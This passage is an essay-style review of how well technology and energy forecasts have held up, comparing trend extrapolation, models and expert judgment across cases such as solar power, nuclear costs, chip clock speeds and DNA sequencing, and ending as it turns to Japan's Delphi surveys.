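Hindcasts show how a method would have performed, but not whether asking experts would have worked better. Meng, Way and colleagues compared the two directly in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021). The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a best guess and a range of possible costs. The researchers also ran four models based on Wright's law or Moore's law, using data up to various past dates. They then compared both sets of forecasts, made at most ten years earlier, with actual costs in 2019.

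They could do this for six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from the European Union's research service, lists them as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

The models did better than the experts' forecasts on both main measures. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

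The models' wider ranges may account for part of the first result. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. But wider ranges can't explain why the models' medians were also closer to the observed costs.

Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies, with median forecasts higher than the costs that followed. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy, social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect. If so, the five misses largely share one cause and provide much less evidence than misses in five unrelated technologies would. Meng and colleagues also caution against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

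The result also doesn't mean that forecasters should shift every cost forecast downwards. Actual costs fell slightly more slowly than Farmer and Lafond's long-range trend forecasts predicted. Experts are sometimes too optimistic as well. For several decades, their forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

Both methods can fail when a trend breaks, as happened with wind power. In the five years after a 2015 survey of experts, wind costs fell much faster than most of them had expected. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind over those years was 35 to 46 percent, two to four times the long-term figure, so extending the long-term curve would also have been too pessimistic. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, experts expected costs in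 2050 to be about half what the earlier survey had predicted.

The experts may have been cautious partly because they feared ridicule, which doesn't affect a formula's output. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent price fall within ten years, even though solar prices had already fallen that much in that time.

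The more general problem is overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often. In their pilot study, forecasters who received briefing material on policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology gave wider ranges than those who had no briefing. Widening the ranges helps if they were too narrow, but it does not necessarily make them more accurate.

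Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics instead. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, then used the answers to choose a learning rate from those of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs 83 to 100 percent of the time. The test covered only these three technologies, all of which got cheaper, but the method can be used where there is no price history to extend.

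### More recent tests

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (November 2026) tested Wright's-law forecasts of wind turbine costs on data that the models had not used. If the forecasts were well calibrated, 30 percent of actual costs should fall below the forecast's 30th percentile, and likewise for other percentiles. More costs fell below these percentiles than expected, so costs were again lower than forecast. Judging by 500 simulated datasets, the gap was small enough to be chance.

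That test compared a model in which turbine costs depend on worldwide experience with one in which they depend on each country's own. Both models passed, and the data couldn't distinguish between them, although they can imply different future costs for a country that builds many turbines while the rest of the world builds few. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds the same difficulty with electrolysis equipment. Even with the same learning rate, its projections differed materially depending on whether experience in one region or with one design carried over to others. A forecast range that allows only for random shocks omits this uncertainty.

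More data about a technology does not necessarily improve forecasts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tried to predict in which years the best available performance would advance, for a range of technological capabilities from 2005 to 2023. One model used only four measures of how that performance had changed in the past, and a second added twenty indicators describing the products on the market. The second model was worse in most years at ranking likely advances above unlikely ones, and the advances it rated as highly likely happened less often than it predicted. The Nordhaus formula had failed in much the same way at predicting costs.

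### Which technologies have data

Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested, 39 are in their chemical category, which includes plastics and metals. Only four are computer or electronic hardware, and none is software. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so those data cover the growth years of the postwar chemical industry and stop before the oil shocks. Removing a random half of the technologies didn't change the basic results, but most of those left would still have been chemicals.

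Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data and kept a recognisable unit throughout. This excludes new technologies and products that companies abandoned after a few years. Even the technologies that qualify can change in ways that cost data don't capture. A television set from the end of the record is much better than one from the beginning, so the price per set understates progress.

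The records are also short. Many have only 15 or 20 yearly figures, which is enough to test one twenty-year forecast at most. The evidence is therefore strongest for horizons of about a decade or less. For longer horizons, it comes from a few products with unusually long records, such as milk, aluminium and transistors.

A cost forecast also doesn't predict what people will do with the cheaper product. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by more than half in an average year. Someone who extended that trend could have estimated when sequencing a genome would cost $1,000, but not which diseases doctors would learn to treat with the results, or when. Low prices don't guarantee that people will buy the product, either. When Gambhir commented on solar prices, the adoption of renewable energy was lagging behind the fall in its cost, partly because of political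 opposition and resistance from established energy companies.

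## Official projections and trends that broke

Governments and companies mostly plan with official projections and rarely use a strict formula like those in the hindcasts. The analysts who make these projections also use their own judgment about which trends will continue. Some have gone wrong by extending a trend that was about to break, and others by not extending one that would continue for decades.

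### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, projected in its 2000 World Energy Outlook that the world would have 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2020, according to an article carried by Energy Bulletin. The world passed that total in about 2009 and had more than 700 GW by 2020.

Extending the trend would have given a better answer. Solar cell production had grown by roughly 20 percent a year during the 1990s, and another twenty years at that rate would have brought the total to about 65 GW, which is too low by a factor of 11 instead of 40.

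The IEA repeated the error for years. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the main scenario in each new outlook started from the latest, higher figure for yearly installations and then held installations flat. The 2018 outlook even projected a fall to 90 GW a year by 2035, which pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) criticised. The world installed about 100 GW in 2018 and about 600 GW in 2024.

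The IEA defends its scenarios by saying that they are not forecasts. In the main one, the agency works out what would follow from policies that governments have already adopted or announced. A critic quoted in pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complained that this lets the agency explain away any error. The defence is reasonable for a single outlook, because nobody at the IEA could have known which subsidies governments would introduce later. It is much weaker for two decades of errors in the same direction, because by then analysts could have extrapolated the pattern of new support for solar power.

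Other energy modellers were also too cautious. According to a summary of *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, they assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, but costs fell by about 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the assumed rate would have reduced costs by 23 percent, while the actual rate reduced them by about 80 percent.

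According to pv magazine, a study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 found that the projections of overall energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar growth were far too low. World energy demand changes by only a few percent a year, and for most of that period solar power was too small to affect the total. An accurate projection of total demand is therefore little evidence that the projections for its parts were accurate.

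The IEA has since raised its forecast for renewable power by 76 percent over two years, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. Its 2025 outlook projects average solar installations of 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That is close to the current rate, so the IEA is again projecting roughly flat installations. It may be right this time, but installations have to stop growing eventually, so a projection repeated every year will at some point be correct.

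### American energy demand

American forecasters of energy demand mostly made the opposite mistake. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared old forecasts for the year 2000 with the 103 exajoules (EJ) the country actually used.

| Forecast for 2000 | Method | Energy use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends and judgment, medium projection | 141 EJ | 37 percent too high |
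| Dupree and West, before the 1973 oil embargo | Past growth rate | 201 EJ | 95 percent too high |
| Dupree, 1975 | The same, adjusted for higher prices and new policies | 172 EJ | 67 percent too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Economic model | 168 EJ | 63 percent too high |

Dupree and West made the last official US energy forecast before the embargo. They had good reason to extend the trend, since energy use had risen in step with the economy for decades. They assumed growth of 3.6 percent a year, close to the rate of the previous twenty years. Actual growth was a little over 1 percent, and over almost three decades that gap made their forecast nearly double actual use. Americans have never come close to using the 201 EJ they forecast, and use about as much energy today as they did in 2000.

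The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 raised prices and drew attention to efficiency, and energy use stopped rising in step with the economy. Failure to foresee the price increases explains only part of the forecasting error. Hudson and Jorgenson forecast energy use with equations fitted to past prices, incomes and energy use. The oil and electricity prices they assumed for 2000 were about right, but their forecast was still 63 percent too high. Craig and colleagues cite work showing that models of this kind produce the correct energy use only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The equations described a relationship between prices and energy use that had since changed.

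More complicated methods didn't help. A review of forecasts by electricity companies from 1972 to 1982 found that economic models did no better than trend extrapolation and judgment. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at an international research institute in Austria, reproduced the results of a multimillion-dollar energy study almost exactly, using a hand calculator and some of the study's input assumptions.

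In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher appraised fifty years of expert forecasts of American population, economics, energy, transport and technology. He argued that accuracy depends mainly on a forecaster's core assumptions, meaning the basic view of the world behind the numbers, and that forecasters use their methods mostly to work out what those assumptions imply. Ascher also found that forecasters keep core assumptions long after they have gone out of date, which he called assumption drag. Population forecasters, for example, went on assuming low birth rates after the baby boom had started.

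Dupree's 1975 revision looks like a case of assumption drag. He knew about the embargo and lowered his forecast, but still expected much of the old growth to return. The IEA's solar projections also fit the idea, although the outdated assumption there was that solar power would remain a small, subsidised industry. Outdated assumptions can therefore lead forecasters either to extend a trend or to refuse to extend one.

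Two forecasts were right partly by luck. The 1963 study by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, was almost exactly right about energy use in 1980. It forecast growth that was too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s, and the errors cancelled out. The energy analyst Amory Lovins, who argued in the 1970s for efficiency and renewable power, was almost exactly right about total energy use in 2000. But his scenario had no nuclear power by then and showed energy use falling when it was rising. Checking the first forecast only in 1980, or the second only in 2000, would make it look better than it was.

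In the 1970s the California Energy Commission correctly predicted part of the slowdown in electricity demand growth, partly because nearly every household in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning and few were left to buy it. The engineer Chauncey Starr had paid less attention to such limits. He extrapolated the rising share of American energy used to generate electricity and projected that it would reach 50 percent in 2000, but the actual share was 33 percent.

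### The cost of nuclear plants

Nuclear cost estimates, like solar forecasts, were too low because forecasters didn't extend a trend. For nuclear power, the trend was rising costs. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* compares utilities' estimates with the final costs of 75 American plants, excluding interest and other financing charges. The figures are in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

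| Construction began | Estimate | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $612 | $1,279 | 109 percent |
| 1968–69 | $741 | $2,180 | 194 percent |
| 1970–71 | $829 | $2,889 | 248 percent |
| 1972–73 | $1,220 | $3,882 | 218 percent |
| 1974–75 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 281 percent |
| 1976–77 | $1,630 | $4,377 | 169 percent |

The utilities raised their estimates, but never by enough. Their estimates for plants begun in 1974 and 1975 were about the same as the final cost of plants begun in 1966 and 1967. Between those two groups, the final cost rose by about 18 percent a year after inflation. Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the industry, accused the industry and the government of having "steadfastly denied adverse cost experience".

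The utilities had some excuse, because they learned the final construction costs late. Plants still under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident took an average of 12 years from the start of construction to commercial operation. In 1974 a utility had few final costs to learn from, and forecasters can repeat an error many times before discovering it when each result takes a decade.

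Extending the American trend to other countries would also have been a mistake. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in many of those countries than in the United States, and in some places and periods they fell.

Forecasters have not solved the problem since. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, checked forecasts from the early 2010s that used learning curves, expert surveys and engineering assessments. Costs rose faster for nuclear power and fell faster for offshore wind than any of the three methods had indicated. Gambhir and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the industries themselves. Offshore wind had competitive auctions, growing demand and ever larger turbines, while nuclear power had huge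 one-off projects, few standard designs and a shrinking pool of skilled firms.

A forecaster who always extended the trend would have beaten the official projections for solar capacity and American nuclear costs, but would have made the same mistake as Dupree and West about energy demand. How well the rule works depends on how well the forecaster can tell when a trend is about to break.

### Chip clock speeds

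A chip's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it runs each second. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in late 2004, a rise of nearly 40 percent a year. The semiconductor industry's 2003 roadmap projected that the rise would continue, to about 15 GHz in 2010, but desktop chips were still running below 4 GHz that year. By 2024 the fastest could reach 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts.

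Processor clock speeds stopped climbing at their earlier rate because of heat. For decades, engineers had lowered the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller, so a chip could hold more and faster transistors without giving off more heat per square centimetre. By the early 2000s, transistors were leaking current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse. From then on, a faster clock meant a hotter chip. Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004.

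In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, warned that chips would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor if the trend continued. Two years later, the roadmap still showed clock speeds rising steeply. Coordinating suppliers through a roadmap couldn't solve the heat problem. The number of transistors on a chip continued to double because engineers used the extra ones to put several processors on the same chip.

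### Aircraft speed

The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour (mph) in 1903. In July 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193 mph, a record for jet aircraft that still stands. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that the speed record rose by about 16 mph a year until 1956, then by 129 mph a year. Another fifty years at the faster rate would have taken it to about 8,600 mph by 2026.

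Planners in the 1960s expected airliners to follow military jets past the speed of sound. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Airlines flew 14 Concordes, which they retired in 2003. Ordinary airliners still cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s.

Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so a supersonic flight burns far more fuel per passenger than a subsonic one. It also makes a sonic boom along its whole route. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the government banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. Military demand for speed also weakened as missiles and satellites took over some of the work of fast aircraft.

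The problem with supersonic airliners was apparent beforehand. In 1964 the FAA had supersonic jets fly over Oklahoma City for six months to see how people would react, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. The end of the rise in military speed records was harder to foresee, because engineers could have built faster planes if someone had been willing to pay for them.

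### The cost of DNA sequencing

Genome sequencing costs fell much faster than their earlier trend. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in October 2007, so the cost had halved roughly every 20 months. Extending that trend gives $1.3 million for October 2011, but the actual cost was less than $8,000.

In about 2008, sequencing centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the cost of sequencing a human genome began to fall faster. Extrapolating this new rate would also have failed. Four more years at the 2007 to 2011 pace would have cut the cost to about $8, but it was still above $1,000 in late 2015.

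People who followed the technology could see the first change, since companies were already selling the new machines by 2006. In 2004, when the institute began funding new sequencing methods, it had also set targets of a $100,000 genome within about five years and a $1,000 genome within ten. Costs fell below $100,000 in 2009 and came close to $1,000 a year or two after the second target date. The targets of specialists working towards a particular technology were therefore a much better guide than the trend line, although the institute was also funding the work to meet them.

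### How often technology jumps ahead of a trend

Three famous cases can't show how common breaks are. AI Impacts studied sudden jumps in technology more systematically to learn how likely one is in AI. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward for good ones, and searched online for graphs with abrupt changes. They collected about ninety suggestions, looked for data, and ended up with 38 trends, including the length of bridges, the size of ships, and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

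The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which puts it 95 years ahead of its trend. The researchers counted a jump of more than 10 years as a discontinuity and called one of at least 100 years large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to rule out an ordinary continuation.

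| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| Large | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced all 14 of the large, robust jumps. The events include the first nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and a superconductor that worked at an unusually high temperature. Many trends had no jump, including particle accelerator energy and the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018.

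The size of a jump, measured in years ahead of trend, depends on how fast the technology had been improving and which curve is fitted to its history. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend partly because earlier explosives had improved so slowly, going from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful in about a thousand years. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of the 1850s, was some 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. Grace found that it was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens faster and fitted the earlier ships better.

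A forecaster could have predicted some of the jumps by watching a different trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. They then crossed four times as fast as the fastest ships. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with the first intercontinental missile flight in 1957.

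Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats that figure as something like an upper bound on the chance that an ordinary trend will have one, because the researchers went looking for jumps.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this bias by starting from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list compiled without regard to discontinuities. Its author thought that 12 of them (24 percent) had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 8 percent. For technologies that do have a discontinuity, he estimated a roughly 1 percent chance of it happening in any given year. Together, these figures imply a chance of just under 1 percent that a given technology will have a discontinuity that passes the stricter test during a ten-year forecast.

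That estimate is rough, since he relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study noted that the two projects shared eight cases. The Wikipedia survey rated seven of them as plausible big jumps, but AI Impacts had confirmed only three. The commenter also noted that some entries, such as robotics, cover many trends, which makes a jump in at least one of them more likely.

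Even an accurate figure would leave out most of the breaks that ruin forecasts. AI Impacts counted only jumps ahead of a trend, so its method could not detect the stalls in clock speeds and aircraft speed. It would probably also have missed the drop in DNA sequencing costs. In four years, costs fell as much as they would have in about 16 years at the earlier rate, but the drop was spread over many quarterly figures, none of them close to ten years ahead of the previous one.

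### Why some trends lasted

The trends that lasted tended to measure something people could improve in several ways, such as the number of transistors on a chip. People also had to keep wanting more of it. After 1970, airlines had more to gain from cheaper seats than from faster flights, so engineers worked on fuel efficiency instead of speed. Solar power kept growing because each fall in price brought in new buyers, and governments paid much of the extra cost in the early years.

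Limits are harder to use as a warning. The heat problem in chips was real and specific, and engineers could calculate roughly when it would arrive. But forecasters have announced many limits that turned out not to exist. Energy modellers often set a minimum for solar costs in their models, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. A forecaster should take a limit more seriously if someone can name its physical cause and show how close the trend is to the limit.

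The evidence for all of this is weak because it comes from a few well-known cases, which people explained after they knew what had happened. In hindsight, people can find an ignored warning before almost any break, but they can also find similar warnings before trends that continued. A fair test would take a large, unselected group of trends, rate each for breadth, demand and nearness to a limit, and then wait to see which broke. Neither AI Impacts nor Craig and colleagues did this.

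## Studies that scored published technology forecasts

Several research teams have tested old technology forecasts by scoring every forecast in a document. This is fairer than judging by the ones people remember because they failed badly, such as the forecasts of supersonic airliners and 15 GHz chips. The teams report success rates from 14 percent to 76 percent, and much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

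### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported how accurate the list had been.

Albright asked eight experts to mark each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant the innovation hadn't happened yet but still might, and a 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower.

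About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many uses of lasers, and their lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. They agreed least about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, later marked the list himself and judged that 49 percent of the forecasts had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. Counting those that came close would raise his figure to 74 percent.

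Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that a responsible person could be found to call each innovation very likely by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. He finds support in a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which works out at 17 to 83 percent. If the second list was less likely than the first, everything on the first must have been above 83 percent. (They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to square with the list.)

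Muehlhauser considers Kahn and Wiener extremely overconfident. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of the answer to a fairly hard quiz question are right 70 to 80 percent of the time. If Kahn and Wiener had assigned 90 percent to each of their 100 innovations, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

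Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those in computers and communication were right, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other fields. If the computing forecasts had all been made with 90 percent confidence, their Brier score would have been a respectable 0.17.

Albright's explanation is that forecasters in 1967 could already see steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing and communications. Someone who expected computers to keep getting cheaper had good reason to expect most businesses to buy them. No such trend supported the forecast of human hibernation. If he is right, event forecasts can be quite reliable when the event depends only on a known trend continuing.

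### The 30 percent rule

Albright's judges had to decide only whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. A team at the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, applied a stricter test for the US Department of Defense. They looked for forecasts that named a date and checked how close it was to the actual date.

Under their rule, a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the forecast date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had a horizon of ten years, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside it. The RAND panel's forecast for fusion power would have succeeded if fusion had arrived between about 1979 and 1993.

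Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300 forecasts in this way and tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its subject or source, affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short horizons did better than long ones. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, about 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those for eleven years or more. That drop is larger than it looks, because the scoring rule allows an error of six years for a twenty-year forecast but less than a year for a three-year one.

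One of the team, Carie Mullins, extended the work in 2012. According to New Space Economy, a trade publication, the analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numeric trends again did best, and short-term forecasts again did better than long-term ones. Six of the eight methods did significantly better than random guessing, but the team couldn't build a model to predict which forecasts would succeed.

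Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts best predict whether an event will happen and quantitative methods best predict when. This is plausible because specialists know which projects have money and a workable design. The date depends on budgets, suppliers and customers, and a trend may capture their combined effect better than a person can. But the evidence about experts is weaker than it sounds. According to the abstract, expert methods produced the highest *number* of forecasts that came true, which could be simply because forecasters used them most.

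They also found that forecasters had predicted events too early about as often as too late. This comparison leaves out the most optimistic forecasts, those of events that never happened, because there is no actual date to measure the error against. The result therefore does not refute the common belief that technologists are too optimistic.

### Trend analysis against experts

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) provides the most direct comparison between trend forecasts and event forecasts. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, commissioned this follow-up study to learn about forecasting over long horizons. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. The analysts could check 435 of them, and 152 of those, or 35 percent,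 succeeded under the 30 percent rule.

| Method | Succeeded | Share | Average date error, if the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48 percent | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41 percent | 7.3 years |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38 percent | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 | 30 percent | 6.7 years |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16 percent | 10.1 years |

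Two other methods had only seven and eight forecasts. Quantitative trend analysis did three times as well as asking experts, and Mullins calculated that chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 times. This seems to strongly support trend forecasts.

Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND report and the other came from an American intelligence report of 2000. The experts' score is therefore in effect a score for the RAND report, and we can't tell from it why the RAND panel did badly. Delphi surveys may not work, 1964 may have been a bad year for forecasting, or Gordon and Helmer may have asked unusually hard questions.

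There is some evidence that the experts' forecasts were harder to get right than the quantitative trend forecasts. The RAND experts were forecasting things like automation with "high-IQ machines", while half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. Forecasters can project population from past data, but they had no comparable data for high-IQ machines. The RAND panel also looked further ahead than most. About a quarter of the expert forecasts had horizons of more than 35 years, and all of those failed. Without them, the experts' success rate would rise to about 22 percent.

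Accuracy ranged more widely among the sources of the quantitative trend forecasts than among the methods in the table. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts were right (68 percent), compared with 17 of 40 in the United Nations report (43 percent). In a report on agriculture by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, 2 of 10 were right, hardly better than the RAND panel's record.

### Two reports from NASA

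The best way to separate the effect of a forecasting method from the effect of the document it appears in would be to compare two reports by the same organisation, from the same time and on the same subject, that used different methods. The two NASA reports in the sample come closest. Both contain forecasts of space technology made in about 1975. *Outlook for Space* used quantitative trend analysis, while *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980-2000* used qualitative trend analysis, meaning that its forecasters described where a technology was heading without extending a numerical series.

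In the quantitative report, 19 of 28 forecasts (68 percent) were right, compared with 15 of 37 (41 percent) in the qualitative one. If all the forecasts were equally hard and independent, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in twenty. But forecasts from the same report share assumptions about budgets and missions, so they are not independent, which makes the evidence for a real difference weaker.

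The analysts also had to use more judgment to score the top-scoring report, *Outlook for Space*. They rated how much interpretation each forecast needed before they could check it. In *Outlook for Space*, every forecast needed some, and 79 percent needed a moderate amount. In the qualitative report, 30 percent needed none, although 14 percent needed a lot.

The two reports give mild support to quantifying trends. They can't show whether extrapolating trends is more accurate than expert predictions of events, because both relied on trends.

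### Problems with scoring everything as a date

Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, warned against drawing major conclusions from it. One reason is that the analysts treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year. This suits forecasts of new machines but is awkward for forecasts of quantities, because the analysts had to ask when each quantity reached the predicted level.

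For example, a 1980 American government report predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The population reached that figure in about 2003, well within the six years the rule allows for a twenty-year horizon. The RAND panel's prediction of 5.1 billion fails because the population reached that figure in about 1988, before the allowed period began in 1989.

The rule also produces some odd failures. Mullins removed 12 forecasts with extreme date errors before running the statistical tests, and according to the study's records, five of them had come true before anyone made them. One forecast in the RAND report was that the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, but the analysts pointed out that the bazooka dated from 1942. Gordon and Helmer's experts had certainly heard of the bazooka, so they must have meant something else, as the analysts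 suspected.

The scoring also left out forecasters' stated confidence. The analysts treated any event that a forecaster called at least 60 percent likely as a flat prediction that it would happen, and dropped forecasts between 40 and 60 percent. A forecaster who said "probably" and was wrong four times out of ten would be well calibrated, but would score the same as one who claimed certainty each time and was wrong just as often.

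The comparison with guessing also has problems. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time. The estimate assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years and averages, over horizons of 1 to 36 years, the share of those years that the rule would count as a success. But every forecast in the study looked at least ten years ahead, and the rule accepts a wider range of years at longer horizons. Averaging over 10 to 36 years raises the estimate to 25 percent. Mullins also concluded that all the methods were better than guessing, on the grounds that none was significantly worse. That doesn't follow, and the experts' 16 percent was below both estimates. Quantitative trend analysis and models scored well above both.

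These results also undermine two earlier findings. One was that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen, but after Mullins removed the extreme cases, the predicted event had happened, early or late, for only 19 of 58 expert forecasts, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from quantitative trends. The other was that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, but forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36 percent of the time and ten-year forecasts 34 percent. Accuracy may have stopped falling after ten years, or the decline may not show because the rule allowed larger errors at longer horizons.

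### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more positive conclusion. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment armies would have by 2020. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, an Army planning project and a novel. From these they drew 81 statements, such as "A robotic (unmanned?) ground vehicle will be used as a scout".

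Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted if someone in any technologically developed country had successfully tested a complete system, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, though most of their marks were 0 or 1. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

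The average mark was 0.76. Under looser criteria, 66 of the 81 forecasts (81 percent) were at least half right, and 72 (89 percent) had pointed to a direction of research that was still active and promising. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) repeated the claim for a NATO audience as "76% or better".

Kott and Perconti had good reason to ask whether each technology existed somewhere in the world rather than how widely armies used it. Armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment in quantity, and nobody in 1996 could have been expected to forecast the wars. But that test is easy to pass, and some of the forecasts were very safe, such as the predictions that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and that drones would serve as scouts. Israel had been using drones as scouts since before any of the forecasts. One forecaster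 expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform, so one of the two was almost bound to be right.

The more serious problem is that the score leaves out events the forecasts missed. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this as a profound limitation, common to studies of this kind, and note that failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon can be as damaging as expecting one that never comes.

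### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has the longest series of technology forecasts that anyone has checked. Its government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971, asking when each of several hundred or more developments will happen over the next thirty years. Later panels of experts judge whether each one has been fully realised, partly realised or not realised.

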